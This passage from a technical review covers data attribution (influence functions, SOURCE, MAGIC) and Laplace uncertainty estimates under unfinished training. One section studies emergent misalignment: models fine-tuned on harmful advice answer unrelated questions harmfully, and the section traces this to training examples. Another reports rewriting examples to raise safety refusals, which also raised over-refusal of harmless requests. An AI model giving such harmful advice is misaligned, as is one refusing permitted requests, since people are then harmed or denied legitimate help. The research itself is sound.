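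They say the two kinds of score are similar because the inverse of a damped low-rank Hessian is close to the identity matrix divided by the damping λ. This is true only in flat directions. With damping of 0.01 in the two-parameter example, 1/λ is 100, while the inverse is 50 along y, the flat direction, and 0.1 along x, the steep one.

### A controlled test of retrieval

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues published a test with a stronger standard of relevance. They chose a property, such as a grammatical rule, and trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had the property. They kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong, and checked whether they could use influence scores to find the removed sentences.

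The models were versions of GPT-2 trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. The four grammatical properties were:

- quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars", but not "There are all cars");
- question word order ("Which girls ran?", but not "Which ran girls?");
- words such as "anymore" that need a negative;
- reflexive pronouns ("The boy hurt himself", but not "herself").

The factual test used relations such as the one between Warsaw and Poland. For each sentence in a sample of about 5 million, the researchers subtracted its influence on the wrong version of a test item from its influence on the right version, then ranked the sentences by the difference. The success rate was the share of the ten highest-ranked sentences that had the property being tested. The baseline was BM25, a standard search formula based on shared words.

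| Property | Best influence method | Success rate, largest models | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantifiers after "there" | K-FAC | 86% | Lower |
| Question word order | K-FAC | At most 51% | About equal |
| Words that need a negative | K-FAC | At most 51% | Lower |
| Reflexive pronouns | K-FAC | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, general corpus | TrackStar | 35% | Lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | TrackStar | 26% | Lower |

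Gradient similarity was the weakest influence method throughout, and K-FAC did almost as well as TrackStar on facts. In a smaller run on the grammatical properties, EK-FAC's extra pass over the data raised the average success rate only slightly, from K-FAC's 55.9 per cent to 56.1 per cent.

BM25's low scores on facts partly reflect the test design. Subtracting the score for a wrong answer leaves BM25 only the answer word to match, so a sentence that mentions only France ranks about as high as one that mentions both Paris and France. BM25 did much better when the researchers ranked sentences by the correct statement alone.

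Retrieved text could be relevant even when the success rate was low. Many sentences that lacked the grammatical property had related structures, such as "the boy hurt his knee" for reflexives. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of K-FAC's top ten mentioned only one of the two names and 19 per cent mentioned both. Fragments without a full verb, such as a place and a date, made up 22 per cent of the top ten. Most mentioned a correct name, so they overlap with the first two groups. The researchers attribute the fragments to scaling gradients to unit length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

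The factual test was also worse at isolating its property. Removing the relevant sentences lowered accuracy by only 3.7 points on the general corpus's facts, compared with 32 points on words that need a negative.

### Removing influential text and retraining

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether influence scores find sentences that changed the model, not just sentences with a given property. They trained five models with 67 million weights on Wikipedia and used EK-FAC to score every sentence for 15 grammatical rules. Among the sentences that did not use a rule directly, they removed the 60,000 most influential, 2.5 per cent of the corpus, and retrained from scratch.

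For every rule and every model, accuracy fell further than it did after removing random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 points, with a median of about 12. Removing the 60,000 sentences that BM25 ranked highest lowered accuracy less. BM25 can therefore be better at finding reflexive pronouns but worse at finding the other sentences that help a model learn to use them.

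These models were not at a minimum of their training loss. The researchers computed scores at the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss, after 14 to 17 of 40 passes through the data. Each retrained model started from the same initial weights, was trained on the remaining data in the same order, and was tested after the same number of passes. The scores therefore identified influential groups of sentences despite unfinished training, at least when the retrained model was trained for equally few passes. Some of the largest drops were for rules the original models had barely learned.

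Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested influence scores further from convergence. They studied induction heads, parts of a transformer that continue a repeated pattern, in Pythia models with 14 to 160 million weights. They used EK-FAC to score text from the stretch of pretraining in which these heads form. Removing up to 10 per cent of the text with the highest scores delayed the heads' formation, while repeating that text made them form sooner. Removing or repeating the same amount of randomly chosen text had little effect.

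With more training, the altered models reached similar final levels. The influential text had changed when the heads formed but had little effect on whether they formed. An influence score can therefore be accurate for a model stopped midway through training but wrong for the same model trained longer.

### Tracing emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour to behave badly in unrelated situations. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues investigated which training examples cause it in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026). They used low-rank adapters to fine-tune OLMo 3 7B for one pass on 5,900 examples of harmful advice about cars, careers or education. They asked the fine-tuned model 44 unrelated questions, and another model rated the answers from 0 to 9. Answers rated below 3 counted as misaligned.

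The researchers estimated each training example's influence on the probability of the worse-rated answers relative to the better-rated ones. They tested these scores by removing examples and fine-tuning again, with 12 combinations of initial adapter weights and data order for each test.

The model trained on all the career advice gave misaligned answers about 45 per cent of the time. Removing the 20 per cent of examples with the highest EK-FAC scores lowered this to about 40 per cent, and removing the 20 per cent with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55 per cent. Removing a random 20 per cent made almost no difference. When the researchers trained on one tenth of the data at a time, higher-scoring tenths generally produced more misalignment, including in the middle of the ranking.

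This is good evidence that the ranking reflects real effects, although the formula in the paper assumes a global minimum and training lasted one pass through the data. It is much weaker evidence that filtering works as a remedy, because the model was still misaligned 40 per cent of the time after losing a fifth of its data. Part of the ranking may also reflect how well each example teaches the narrow task. Models trained on the lowest-scoring 20 per cent gave bad advice within the original subject just under 80 per cent of the time, instead of 95 per cent.

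WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text, separated good advice from bad almost perfectly in a half-and-half mixture, and did so better than EK-FAC. Yet filtering by EK-FAC changed the misalignment rate at least as much as filtering by WildGuard. Scores from other models worked less well for OLMo than OLMo's own, so an auditor can't safely substitute a similar model for the one under investigation.

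### Rewriting influential examples

An influence score predicts how a model would change if a training example counted for slightly more or less. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared this kind of reweighting with changing what the example teaches. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion weights and studied abstention, a model's tendency to decline a question that has no reliable answer. They used EK-FAC to find the 2.5 per cent of the data that should most encourage abstention and the 2.5 per cent that should most discourage it.

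When the researchers retrained the models, deleting these examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes opposite to the prediction. Other weights had no consistent effect either. Replacing the examples' answers with ones that declined to answer made the models abstain more, and replacing them with direct answers made them abstain less. Both changes generally had larger effects than rewriting random examples.

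A test on safety refusals gave similar results. After retraining on the original data, OLMo2-7B scored 0.79 on a benchmark of harmful requests, where higher is safer. The score rose to 0.88 when the examples that most encouraged refusal were rewritten so that their answers refused. Rewriting random examples gave 0.80, and deleting the influential examples gave 0.78. Rewriting the influential examples also made the model refuse more harmless requests, lowering its score on XSTest, a benchmark for over-refusal, from 0.52 to 0.25.

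Luo and colleagues point out that rewriting doesn't test the original influence prediction, because the new answer has a different gradient. If g_old and g_new are the gradients of the old and new versions, the estimated change in the weights is H⁻¹(g_old − g_new)/N. The original score includes only the g_old term.

Influence estimates may also be less sensitive to unfinished training when an example is rewritten than when it is deleted. In the two-parameter example, changing a label from 3 to 7 raises the value of y at the minimum by 0.04. The influence estimate at the stopping point is also 0.04, although the estimate for deleting the example has the wrong sign. The term missing from the estimate depends on the example's own curvature, which is the same for both labels, so it cancels. In a language model, a new answer generally changes the curvature, and Luo and colleagues didn't test whether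 any such cancellation occurs. A simpler explanation for their result is that a new answer adds information, while deletion only removes some.

Deletion worked for Paulo and colleagues but not for Luo and colleagues, perhaps because Paulo's group removed 20 per cent of a small, uniform data set, while Luo's removed 2.5 per cent of a more varied one. The effect of the smaller deletion would be harder to distinguish from training noise.

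### Separating the sources of error

When two methods use the same checkpoint, examples and test items, unfinished training affects both. K-FAC's advantage over gradient similarity in the November test therefore comes mainly from how it treats curvature. In the emergent-misalignment study, EK-FAC was only slightly better than gradient similarity, so the benefit of modelling curvature varies by task. Neither comparison shows how much less accurate K-FAC is than the exact Hessian.

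Training randomness also affects influence scores. When Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned the same model with different seeds, the scores had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Sindlinger and colleagues used one seed for each training budget, so some of the differences between their models could be due to chance.

The results also depend on which influence is measured. In the November test, subtracting the influence on the wrong sentence was essential for reflexive pronouns and words that need a negative. For the other properties, the influence on the correct sentence alone gave similar rankings. The comparison used the same models for both measures, so a difference in convergence can't explain these results.

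None of these language-model studies isolates the effect of non-convergence. In the 2024 checkpoint study, training time, memorization and gradient size changed together. In the November study, the different token budgets changed the amount of data and sometimes the model size. The closest measurement is the non-convergence gap that Bae and colleagues found in a two-layer transformer, but it measures the distance between model outputs, not the error in influence scores.

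The models of Dai and colleagues would suit a direct test because they are small enough to retrain hundreds of times and were trained well past the checkpoint used for scoring. Researchers could compute scores at several checkpoints from one run, using the same EK-FAC settings and test items, and measure the full-data gradient at each. They could then retrain without the chosen sentences, both to the same point in training and until the gradient is close to zero, and compare each set of scores with both results.

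## Data attribution that follows the training run

An influence function uses only the final weights, so it relies on an assumption about how training produced them. Unrolled differentiation, or unrolling, instead differentiates the training updates. It gives the change in the final weights when one example counts for slightly less throughout the run. This quantity exists wherever training stopped, and computing it doesn't require inverting a Hessian.

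### How one example's effect travels through a run

As in the influence derivation, let example z lose weight ε, with ε = 1/N for removal. Each step of gradient descent becomes

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − η[g(θₖ) − εg_z(θₖ)],

where g is the gradient of the training loss and g_z that of z alone. Let rₖ be the derivative of θₖ with respect to ε. It starts at zero, because the initial weights don't depend on the data. Differentiating the update gives

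rₖ₊₁ = (I − ηHₖ)rₖ + ηg_z(θₖ).

Each training step adds a new change to the parameters from example z and multiplies the earlier changes by I − ηHₖ, where η is the learning rate and Hₖ is the Hessian of the loss at step k. By the end of a T-step run, the change from step k has been multiplied by (I − ηH_{T−1})⋯(I − ηH_{k+1}). Along a direction of curvature h, each factor is 1 − ηh, so changes shrink quickly in directions of high positive curvature, persist in flat directions, and grow in directions of negative curvature. With mini-batches, z adds a change only at steps whose batch contains it.

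The calculation can run backward or forward through the training steps. The backward method starts from the gradient of a measured quantity, such as the loss on one prompt, and multiplies it by the same factors from the last step to the first. One pass scores every training example for that quantity, but it needs the weights from every step in reverse order. For a model with a billion weights at four bytes each, saving 100,000 steps would take 400 terabytes. The forward method, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues use, updates r alongside the weights during training. It stores no past steps, but it needs a separate vector as large as the model for each example or group of examples.

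### Replacing the steps with a few segments

Bae and colleagues found in 2024 that no one had applied exact unrolling to a model with more than 300,000 weights. Their method, SOURCE, approximates unrolling from a few checkpoints. It divides the training run into segments and assumes that within each segment, the gradients and Hessians vary around fixed averages and are independent from step to step.

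Take a segment of K steps with learning rate η, and a direction in which the average Hessian has eigenvalue σ. The pushes form a geometric series:

η[1 + (1 − ησ) + … + (1 − ησ)ᴷ⁻¹] = [1 − (1 − ησ)ᴷ]/σ ≈ (1 − e^(−ηKσ))/σ.

SOURCE multiplies z's average gradient by this filter, whereas an influence function multiplies the final gradient by 1/σ. When ηKσ is large, the two multipliers agree. When ηKσ is small, the filter levels off at ηK, because the learning rates limit how far K steps can move the weights. Each later segment then multiplies the result by its own e^(−ηKσ).

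For positive curvature σ, the damped inverse 1/(σ + λ) with λ = 1/(ηK) has nearly the same shape as the function SOURCE uses for a single segment, just as early stopping resembles a penalty on distance from the starting weights. A damped influence function is therefore close to SOURCE with one segment, except that it uses the final gradient and Hessian instead of averages. Damping chosen this way does more than make a matrix invertible. It accounts for directions with curvature well below 1/(ηK), in which training had too little time to approach a minimum. For AdamW, the matching damping differs between weights, as does the penalty that matches its weight decay.

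Negative curvature remains a problem. At σ = −0.01 and ηK = 22.3, the filter gives 25, which has the right sign, while 1/σ gives −100. But at σ = −1 the filter gives about 5 billion. SOURCE avoids such large values by using EK-FAC, an approximation of the curvature that has no negative eigenvalues. SOURCE drops the assumption that the gradient is zero, but it still doesn't use the true curvature.

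### The two-parameter example

The two-parameter run took 223 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, so ηK is 22.3. Its Hessian is constant, so the filter is almost exact. The table shows the factor by which each method multiplies a steady gradient. It includes TracIn, a 2020 method that ignores curvature. At each saved checkpoint, TracIn multiplies the learning rate by the dot product of the training and test examples' gradients, then adds up the results. The TracIn row scales that sum to the whole run.

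| Method | Steep direction x (curvature 10) | Flat direction y (curvature 0.01) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact unrolling, or SOURCE's filter | 0.1 | 20 |
| Influence function, no damping | 0.1 | 100 |
| Influence function, damping 1/(ηK) = 0.045 | 0.1 | 18 |
| TracIn | 22 | 22 |

The influence function predicts the response along x correctly but overstates it along y by a factor of five. TracIn is nearly right along y but overstates the response along x by a factor of more than 200.

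The predicted effect of removing the example labelled 3 depends on the multiplier and on where the example's weight goes. If the other 99 examples share that weight, as they do when retraining averages over the remaining data, the gradient in the recursion is g_z − g instead of g_z. This difference is 0.02 along y at every step. Unrolling then predicts a rise of 20 × 0.02/100 = 0.004, which matches the result of retraining for 223 steps. With a multiplier of 100, the predicted rise is 0.02, which matches the result of training to the minimum.

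If the lost weight disappears, every step is slightly smaller, the run makes less progress, and y falls by about 0.005. Whether the weight disappears makes no difference at a minimum, where g is zero, but it can reverse the sign of the answer in an unfinished run. An auditor should therefore state which kind of removal a score refers to.

### Tests against retraining

The usual test of these methods is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers draw many random subsets of the training data, all the same size, and train several models on each. For each subset, they average the models' results on a test example, then predict that average by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset. The score is the rank correlation between the predictions and the actual averages, averaged over many test examples. A perfect method scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.

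Multiplying every attribution score by five doesn't change this rank correlation. Replacing g_z with g_z − g doesn't change it either, because the subsets are equal in size. A method has a lower correlation when its errors differ between examples, which happens if it magnifies flat directions too much relative to steep ones.

Bae and colleagues used 100 subsets, each containing half the data, and retrained up to 100 times on each. They usually gave SOURCE six checkpoints divided into three segments. On FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing images, SOURCE scored 0.46, influence functions 0.30 and TracIn 0.20. TRAK, which compresses gradients by random projection and treats the model as linear around its final weights, scored 0.08. Averaging the scores from ten separately trained models raised SOURCE to 0.53 and influence functions to 0.45. TRAK, which combines models differently, reached 0.26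 with ten. SOURCE's lead over influence functions is therefore half as large when the auditor can train ten models.

Those models had trained almost to convergence. To test unfinished ones, the researchers gave random labels to 30 per cent of the FashionMNIST images and stopped training after three epochs. They ran a similar test on data about the strength of concrete. On both tasks SOURCE scored highest and influence functions scored below TracIn. The two-parameter example suggests that influence functions did worse because, in a short run, few directions are steep enough for curvature to have much effect, so ignoring curvature does less harm than dividing by it.

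The researchers also trained image classifiers in two stages, for example on digits rotated by 0, 15, 45 and 60 degrees and then on digits rotated by 30 degrees, and traced the final model's behaviour to the first-stage data. For influence functions, they pooled the data from both stages. SOURCE computes the first-stage effect and multiplies it by the second stage's e^(−ηKσ). If the two-parameter run continued for another 223 steps on new data with the same curvature, 80 per cent of an earlier effect along y would remain, but none of an earlier effect along x would. In both unfinished and two-stage training, SOURCE using a single model typically beat the other methods averaged over ten models.

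One weakness of the comparison is that some of SOURCE's advantage may come from a limit on how much it magnifies any direction. In the 20-epoch FashionMNIST run, one SOURCE segment can't magnify a direction more than 192 times. The influence functions had damping of only 10⁻⁸, so they could magnify a flat direction up to 100 million times. An influence function could adopt SOURCE's limit without any extra checkpoints.

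A smaller experiment better isolates the effect of convergence. The researchers trained linear and logistic regressions, whose losses have no separate minima that retraining could reach, and varied the number of epochs. SOURCE's lead over influence functions was large after a few epochs and shrank as training continued. When the researchers instead computed influence functions at the exact minimum and compared them with other exact minima, the scores were high even when they removed a single example. For neural networks, every method did badly on single removals, where noise from retraining hides the effect.

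### Solving for the inverse more accurately

Some of the error blamed on unfinished training comes from approximating the inverse Hessian. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) starts from the EK-FAC estimate and improves it with an iterative solver called ASTRA. Each iteration multiplies the current estimate by the damped Gauss-Newton Hessian, measures how far the result is from the target gradient, and uses EK-FAC to choose the correction. ASTRA usually converged within 200 iterations, and it works with both influence functions and SOURCE.

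The plain iterative solver that Koh and Liang used can need thousands of iterations, and stopping it early has the same effect as stopping training early. Stopping after J iterations with step size α in effect adds damping of 1/(αJ), which distorts the flat directions most. When Wang and colleagues kept only the parts of the estimate in high-curvature directions, the datamodeling scores fell substantially. Accurate attribution therefore depends on the flat directions, which are also where training is furthest from finished.

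The ASTRA paper sets the influence functions' damping to the values that SOURCE implies, 0.0052 for the 20-epoch FashionMNIST run and 0.10 for the three-epoch one. In many settings, influence functions with ASTRA scored about 0.5 with one model, and averaging over models often raised this to 0.6. The largest gain was for a convolutional network, where the averaged score rose from 0.25 with EK-FAC alone to 0.6. The largest model tested was GPT-2, and measuring the true effects for it took 1,000 fine-tuning runs.

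### Exact unrolling with MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) return to exact unrolling in *MAGIC*. They avoid storing every step by using REPLAY, an algorithm from *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (2025). REPLAY saves a few states and reruns parts of training to recover the others, and the number of saved states grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. One backward pass is enough to predict the effect of removing any subset of the training data, because the derivative doesn't depend on the subset, as *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) notes.

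These methods also predict a different quantity. MAGIC predicts what a specific training run would have produced with the same initial weights and batch order but without certain examples, rather than the average result of new runs. This removes the noise of retraining.

When Ilyas and Engstrom removed a random 1 per cent of the training data, MAGIC's datamodeling score was 0.96 for a small image classifier, while the existing methods reached about 0.25. For Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion weights, fine-tuned with a low-rank adapter, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the other methods did no better than chance. These figures aren't comparable with SOURCE's, because predicting the effect of removing 1 per cent of the data in a fixed run is much easier than predicting the average effect, over many runs, of removing half. MAGIC's accuracy also fell as the share removed grew towards 20 per cent,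 because its predictions use a derivative, which describes only small changes.

MAGIC works only if the derivative changes smoothly with the weights given to the examples, and many standard training recipes don't meet this condition. For the language models, the researchers added a small constant inside AdamW's square root to stop the derivatives from growing out of control. Treating the first few hundred steps as part of the initialization can also help, but then MAGIC cannot score the data from those steps. Each test example also needs its own backward pass, which takes three to five times as much compute as training.

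Attribution is harder over long runs. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) reports that MAGIC's numbers overflowed on a full run of a model with 86 million weights. Limiting the size of the gradients in the backward pass stopped the overflow, but the datamodeling score was only 0.17 to 0.22. The scores were 0.86 to 0.99 in four windows of 100 steps, each starting from an intermediate checkpoint of a model with 152 million weights.

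Negative curvature is a plausible cause. If ησ stays at −0.01 along some direction, each step multiplies an earlier push along it by 1.01. The push grows 2.7 times as large after 100 steps and about 10⁴³ times as large after 10,000, too large for an ordinary 32-bit number. In a real run, higher-order terms limit the growth, but a first derivative leaves them out, so even an exact derivative may hold only for changes far smaller than removing one example. The image classifier on which MAGIC did so well was trained for only 600 steps.

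### Effects on the spread of outcomes

A single run can't show how an example changes the range of models that training might produce. Mlodozeniec and colleagues use the term "distributional attribution" for predicting this change. They train several models with different random seeds, shift each model by its estimated response to removing the example, and compare the shifted set with the original.

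In a small regression task, removing the example that most affected the distribution of predictions made them much more uncertain but barely moved their average. Removing a different example changed the average most. On MNIST, removing examples chosen with influence functions to reduce the variation between runs did reduce it when the model was retrained. The linear datamodeling score would miss such effects because it compares only averages.

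They also measured how quickly influence functions approach unrolling. For a small network trained on the concrete data, the correlation between the two sets of predictions rose during training to about 0.9 and was higher at lower learning rates. Their proof that the two converge requires the learning rates to sum to infinity, which never happens in a real training run. In that limit, SOURCE's filter becomes 1/σ in every direction of positive curvature.

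### What an auditor needs

| Method | Needed from the training run | Largest model in these tests | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | Several checkpoints and their learning rates | GPT-2, 120 million weights | 0.20 on FashionMNIST, half the data removed |
| SOURCE | About six checkpoints, learning rates, step counts and AdamW's divisors | GPT-2 | 0.46 on the same test |
| Influence functions with ASTRA | Final weights and a damping value | GPT-2 | About 0.5 in many settings, half the data removed |
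| MAGIC | Initial state, exact batch order and a smooth, repeatable training procedure | Gemma-2B with an adapter | 0.97, with 1 per cent removed and the seed fixed |
| Distributional attribution by unrolling | A response vector updated during training, for several runs | A small network | About 0.9 correlation with influence functions late in training |

All of these methods also need the training data. SOURCE computes curvature and training gradients at every checkpoint, so with six checkpoints it takes about six times as much compute as an influence function. Averaging the weights within each segment first reduces the compute, but it lowered the score on FashionMNIST from 0.46 to 0.42. Bae and colleagues warn that gradients and Hessians may change too much during the pretraining of large transformers for a few segments to be enough.

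A developer can save all this material if it plans to before training starts. Outside auditors usually receive only the final weights, though a few open models come with intermediate checkpoints. MAGIC is the hardest to apply afterwards, because it requires a smooth training run, and a run can't be made smooth after it has finished.

An auditor who has the final weights and a sample of the training data can still make two corrections if the developer discloses the learning-rate schedule. The first replaces ηK with the sum of the learning rates over all steps, whose inverse is the damping for plain gradient descent. The second subtracts the average training gradient from each example's gradient to account for the weight that the other examples take over. In the two-parameter example, these corrections change the influence estimate for the example labelled 3 from −0.02 to 0.0036, close to the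 true 0.004. The estimate is this close partly because the difference between the two gradients stays constant throughout that run, whereas in a neural network it generally changes.

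## Laplace approximations of uncertainty

Influence functions use the inverse Hessian to estimate how a model's weights would change if its training data changed. The Laplace approximation uses the same matrix to estimate how tightly the data constrain the weights. If many settings of the weights fit the training data about equally well but give different answers to a new prompt, the model's answer to that prompt deserves little confidence.

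### A Gaussian around the trained weights

The approximation starts from a prior, a probability distribution over the weights before training. The prior is usually a Gaussian centred on zero with precision λ (one divided by the variance) for every weight. Combining it with the training data gives the posterior, the distribution over the weights after training. For the standard losses, the negative log posterior equals, up to a constant, the sum of the losses on all N training examples plus ½λ‖θ‖². In this section, L is this total, not the average loss, and g and H are its gradient and Hessian.

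For a small change δ from the trained weights θ*, the posterior density is proportional to

exp(−g·δ − ½δᵀHδ).

At a minimum g is zero, which leaves a Gaussian centred on θ* with covariance H⁻¹. Away from a minimum, completing the square gives

g·δ + ½δᵀHδ = ½(δ + H⁻¹g)ᵀH(δ + H⁻¹g) − ½gᵀH⁻¹g.

The covariance is still H⁻¹, but the centre moves to the end of the Newton step.

Developers can also use the approximation to choose λ without setting aside held-out data. They pick the λ with the highest evidence, which is the probability of the training data averaged over all the weights that the prior allows. For a model with d weights, integrating the Gaussian gives

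log evidence ≈ −L(θ*) + ½gᵀH⁻¹g + ½d log λ − ½ log det H.

The standard formula omits ½gᵀH⁻¹g, the Newton decrement, so its result is too low by that amount.

For a given stopping point, more data makes the Laplace approximation worse. Suppose the loss in the two-parameter example is the whole negative log posterior. At the stopping point (0, 1), the approximation centres y at 1 instead of 5, with a standard deviation of 10. Both errors are small, since the centre is off by only 0.4 standard deviations and the log evidence is too low by 0.08. If the loss is instead an average over 100 examples and the prior is very weak, the negative log posterior is 100 times the loss. The standard deviation then falls to 1, the centre is off by 4 standard deviations, and the log evidence is too low by 8.

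### How unfinished training changes the error bars

The covariance H⁻¹ doesn't contain g. On a quadratic loss with a fixed prior, stopping early moves the centre of the Gaussian and leaves its width unchanged. The width changes when the developer uses the evidence to choose the prior. The standard formula is highest when

λ = γ/‖θ*‖²,

where γ is the effective number of weights that the data determine. Each eigenvector adds h/(h + λ) to γ, where h is the curvature from the data alone.

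In the version with 100 examples, h is 1 along y. With a prior on y only, the formula gives λ = 0.62 at the stopped value y = 1, which is a prior standard deviation of 1.3. At the minimum of the penalized loss, it gives λ = 0.042, a standard deviation of 4.9. The formula gives a narrower prior when y is small, but here y is small only because training stopped, so the error bar on y is 20 per cent too narrow.

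In a network, the error bars can also be too wide. Weights start at random values, and training hardly changes them in flat directions. The initial values that remain in those directions increase ‖θ*‖², which lowers λ and widens the error bars.

When MacKay applied the method to neural networks in 1992, he retrained the network after every change to λ. Retraining now takes too much computation, so developers usually change λ and keep the old weights. The new λ changes the loss, so even a network that had reached a minimum is no longer at one.

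### Why negative curvature is worse

If the Hessian H has a negative eigenvalue, the approximation is not a Gaussian at all, whereas a nonzero gradient only puts the Gaussian in the wrong place. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue −0.1, the approximate density grows without limit as the weights move away, so its integral is infinite, and the covariance formula gives a variance of −10. The evidence formula may still return an ordinary-looking number, because it uses the determinant of H, which is the product of the eigenvalues and so is positive when two of them are negative.

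To keep the covariance positive definite, most implementations use the Gauss-Newton Hessian for the data and add λ to every eigenvalue. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) uses the Fisher information instead. The two matrices are equal for the standard losses.

The substitute can give a plausible answer even where the true curvature is negative. The earlier one-weight model has negative curvature at w = 0.5. The approximation at that point is a Gaussian centred on 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1, but the nearest peak of the posterior is at w = 1, where the standard deviation is 0.5.

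### Using the minimum of a linear model

Linearized Laplace gives the Gauss-Newton Hessian a firmer justification. It replaces the network's output f(θ, x) with a straight-line approximation around the trained weights,

f(θ*, x) + J(x)(θ − θ*),

where J(x) holds the derivatives of the output with respect to the weights. The loss of this linear model is convex, and its Hessian at θ* is exactly the Gauss-Newton Hessian plus λI. The network's own output serves as the prediction, and the linear model supplies the error bar around it.

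The linear model has the same gradient at θ* as the network, so if training stopped early, θ* isn't the linear model's minimum either. In *Adapting the Linearised Laplace Model Evidence for Modern Deep Learning*, Antorán, Janz and colleagues (2022) keep the derivatives and curvature from the trained weights but find the linear model's own minimum. They alternate between minimizing the linear model's loss and choosing the λ with the highest evidence at that minimum. The linear model's loss is convex, so minimizing it takes far less work than training the network to a minimum. The method changes only the error bars on the network's predictions.

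Networks with normalization layers need a second correction. Doubling the weights before such a layer leaves the outputs unchanged but halves the matching entries of J(x). If the whole network shares one λ, the error bars therefore depend on the arbitrary scale of those weights. Giving each normalized layer its own λ removes this dependence, because that λ can shrink by a factor of four to offset the doubling.

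The table shows the average negative log-likelihood on test data, where lower is better. It can be negative for the U-Net, which predicts continuous pixel values. The first three networks have at most 46,000 weights, few enough for the researchers to compute the full Hessian. ResNet-50 has 23 million, so they approximated its Hessian with K-FAC.

| Network and task | Trained weights, one λ | Trained weights, λ per layer | Linear minimum, one λ | Linear minimum, λ per layer |
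|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, digits | 0.310 | 0.162 | 0.162 | 0.162 |
| Small ResNet, digits | 0.252 | 0.236 | 0.017 | 0.016 |
| U-Net, image reconstruction | −1.164 | −1.703 | −1.793 | −2.240 |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.570 | 0.567 | 0.190 | 0.194 |
| ResNet-50 without normalization, CIFAR-10 | 0.412 | 0.360 | 0.249 | 0.193 |

Finding the linear minimum helped most networks a great deal. But for the transformer, giving each layer its own λ worked just as well without finding the minimum.

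The linear problem can be hard to solve. For a fully normalized network like the first ResNet-50, the constant part of the linear model cancels, and the output is J(x)θ. Optimizing this simpler form lowered the score from 0.190 to 0.112. The two forms are equivalent for this network, so the first optimization had probably stopped short of the minimum. The simpler form also improved the score of the ResNet-50 without normalization, for which it isn't exact, so a better test score doesn't guarantee a more faithful approximation.

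The longer Antorán and colleagues trained the network, the further apart the predictions at the trained weights and at the linear minimum grew, both with and without normalization. If early stopping were the main problem, longer training should have brought them closer together. They probably grew apart because training used the old λ, so it was not approaching a minimum of the loss with the new one. The improvements in the table therefore reflect the combined effect of early stopping, changing the penalty and normalization.

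*Sampling-based Inference for Large Linear Models with Application to Linearised Laplace* (Antorán, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) extended the repair to a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's 1.2 million images. The method uses gradient descent both to find the linear minimum and to draw the posterior samples from which it estimates γ. It never stores the covariance matrix.

### Choosing the prior during training

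Online Laplace alternates between training the weights and adjusting λ to raise the evidence. It uses the standard evidence formula throughout, although the weights are far from a minimum for most of the run. *Online Laplace Model Selection Revisited* (Lin, Antorán and Hernández-Lobato, 2023) explains why this can still work.

The first correction keeps the linear term in the expansion of the loss. With squared error and the Gauss-Newton Hessian, the corrected formula gives the exact evidence of the model linearized around the current weights. The standard formula, which drops the linear term, gives a lower bound that is below the exact value by the Newton decrement. If the weights and λ both converge, the gradient is zero and the two formulas agree.

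This also explains why the same omission does more harm after training. The λ that maximizes a lower bound on the evidence can be far from the λ that maximizes the evidence itself. In the example, these values are 0.62 and 0.042. During online training, later steps move the weights and can correct a bad λ. If the developer chooses λ once at the end, the weights no longer change and the gap remains.

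Lin and colleagues compared the two formulas on five small regression data sets, using networks with one hidden layer of 50 units and no normalization. The standard formula gave the best or a close second-best test likelihood on every data set. The corrected formula did about as well on three but was the worst method on the other two. Its tighter bound led to larger changes in λ, which made training unstable.

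Most of the advantage over ordinary training came from more accurate predictions, so we can learn little from these results about the quality of the error bars. The evidence also peaked very early, before the test error reached its lowest point, so it would be a poor guide to when to stop training.

### Laplace approximations for language models

A covariance matrix over all the weights of a language model is too large to store, so researchers usually apply the approximation only to low-rank adapters. Yang and colleagues did this for the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, using adapters with about 6 million weights. The resulting error bars reflect uncertainty only in the adapter weights, and the loss can still have a large gradient with respect to the frozen weights when the adapters are at a minimum.

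Expected calibration error groups answers by the model's confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. After 5,000 steps of fine-tuning on a small set of Winogrande commonsense questions, the error was 31.2 per cent for the ordinary model and 2.1 per cent with Laplace. On a set of easy science questions, Laplace reduced it from 13.4 to 5.4 per cent. Accuracy hardly changed.

This study varied the stopping point by fine-tuning for 10,000 steps and applying Laplace at a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Laplace usually improved calibration throughout the run, but the ordinary model also grew more overconfident with further training, which left more to correct. The error bars were therefore useful at many stopping points, but the comparison can't show whether they became more or less accurate as the gradient shrank.

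A newer study found less favourable results for choosing λ by the evidence. In *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA*, Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera (2026) fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, an older language model, on three sentiment data sets and a news-classification task, AG News. They trained the adapters without a penalty and added the prior afterwards, so the loss in the Laplace formula was not the one that training reduced.

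Their own method estimates λ before fine-tuning. Under the Bayesian model, a single unknown change to the weights accounts for all the pretrained model's systematic errors, so the errors on different examples should be correlated. The strength of the correlation shows how large the change is likely to be. The table gives expected calibration errors in per cent for runs with 1,024 examples, a fifth of them held out. Temperature scaling, a simple alternative to Laplace, adjusts all the model's confidences with one number fitted to the held-out data.

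| Task | No correction | Laplace, λ from evidence | Laplace, λ estimated before training | Laplace, λ from held-out data | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
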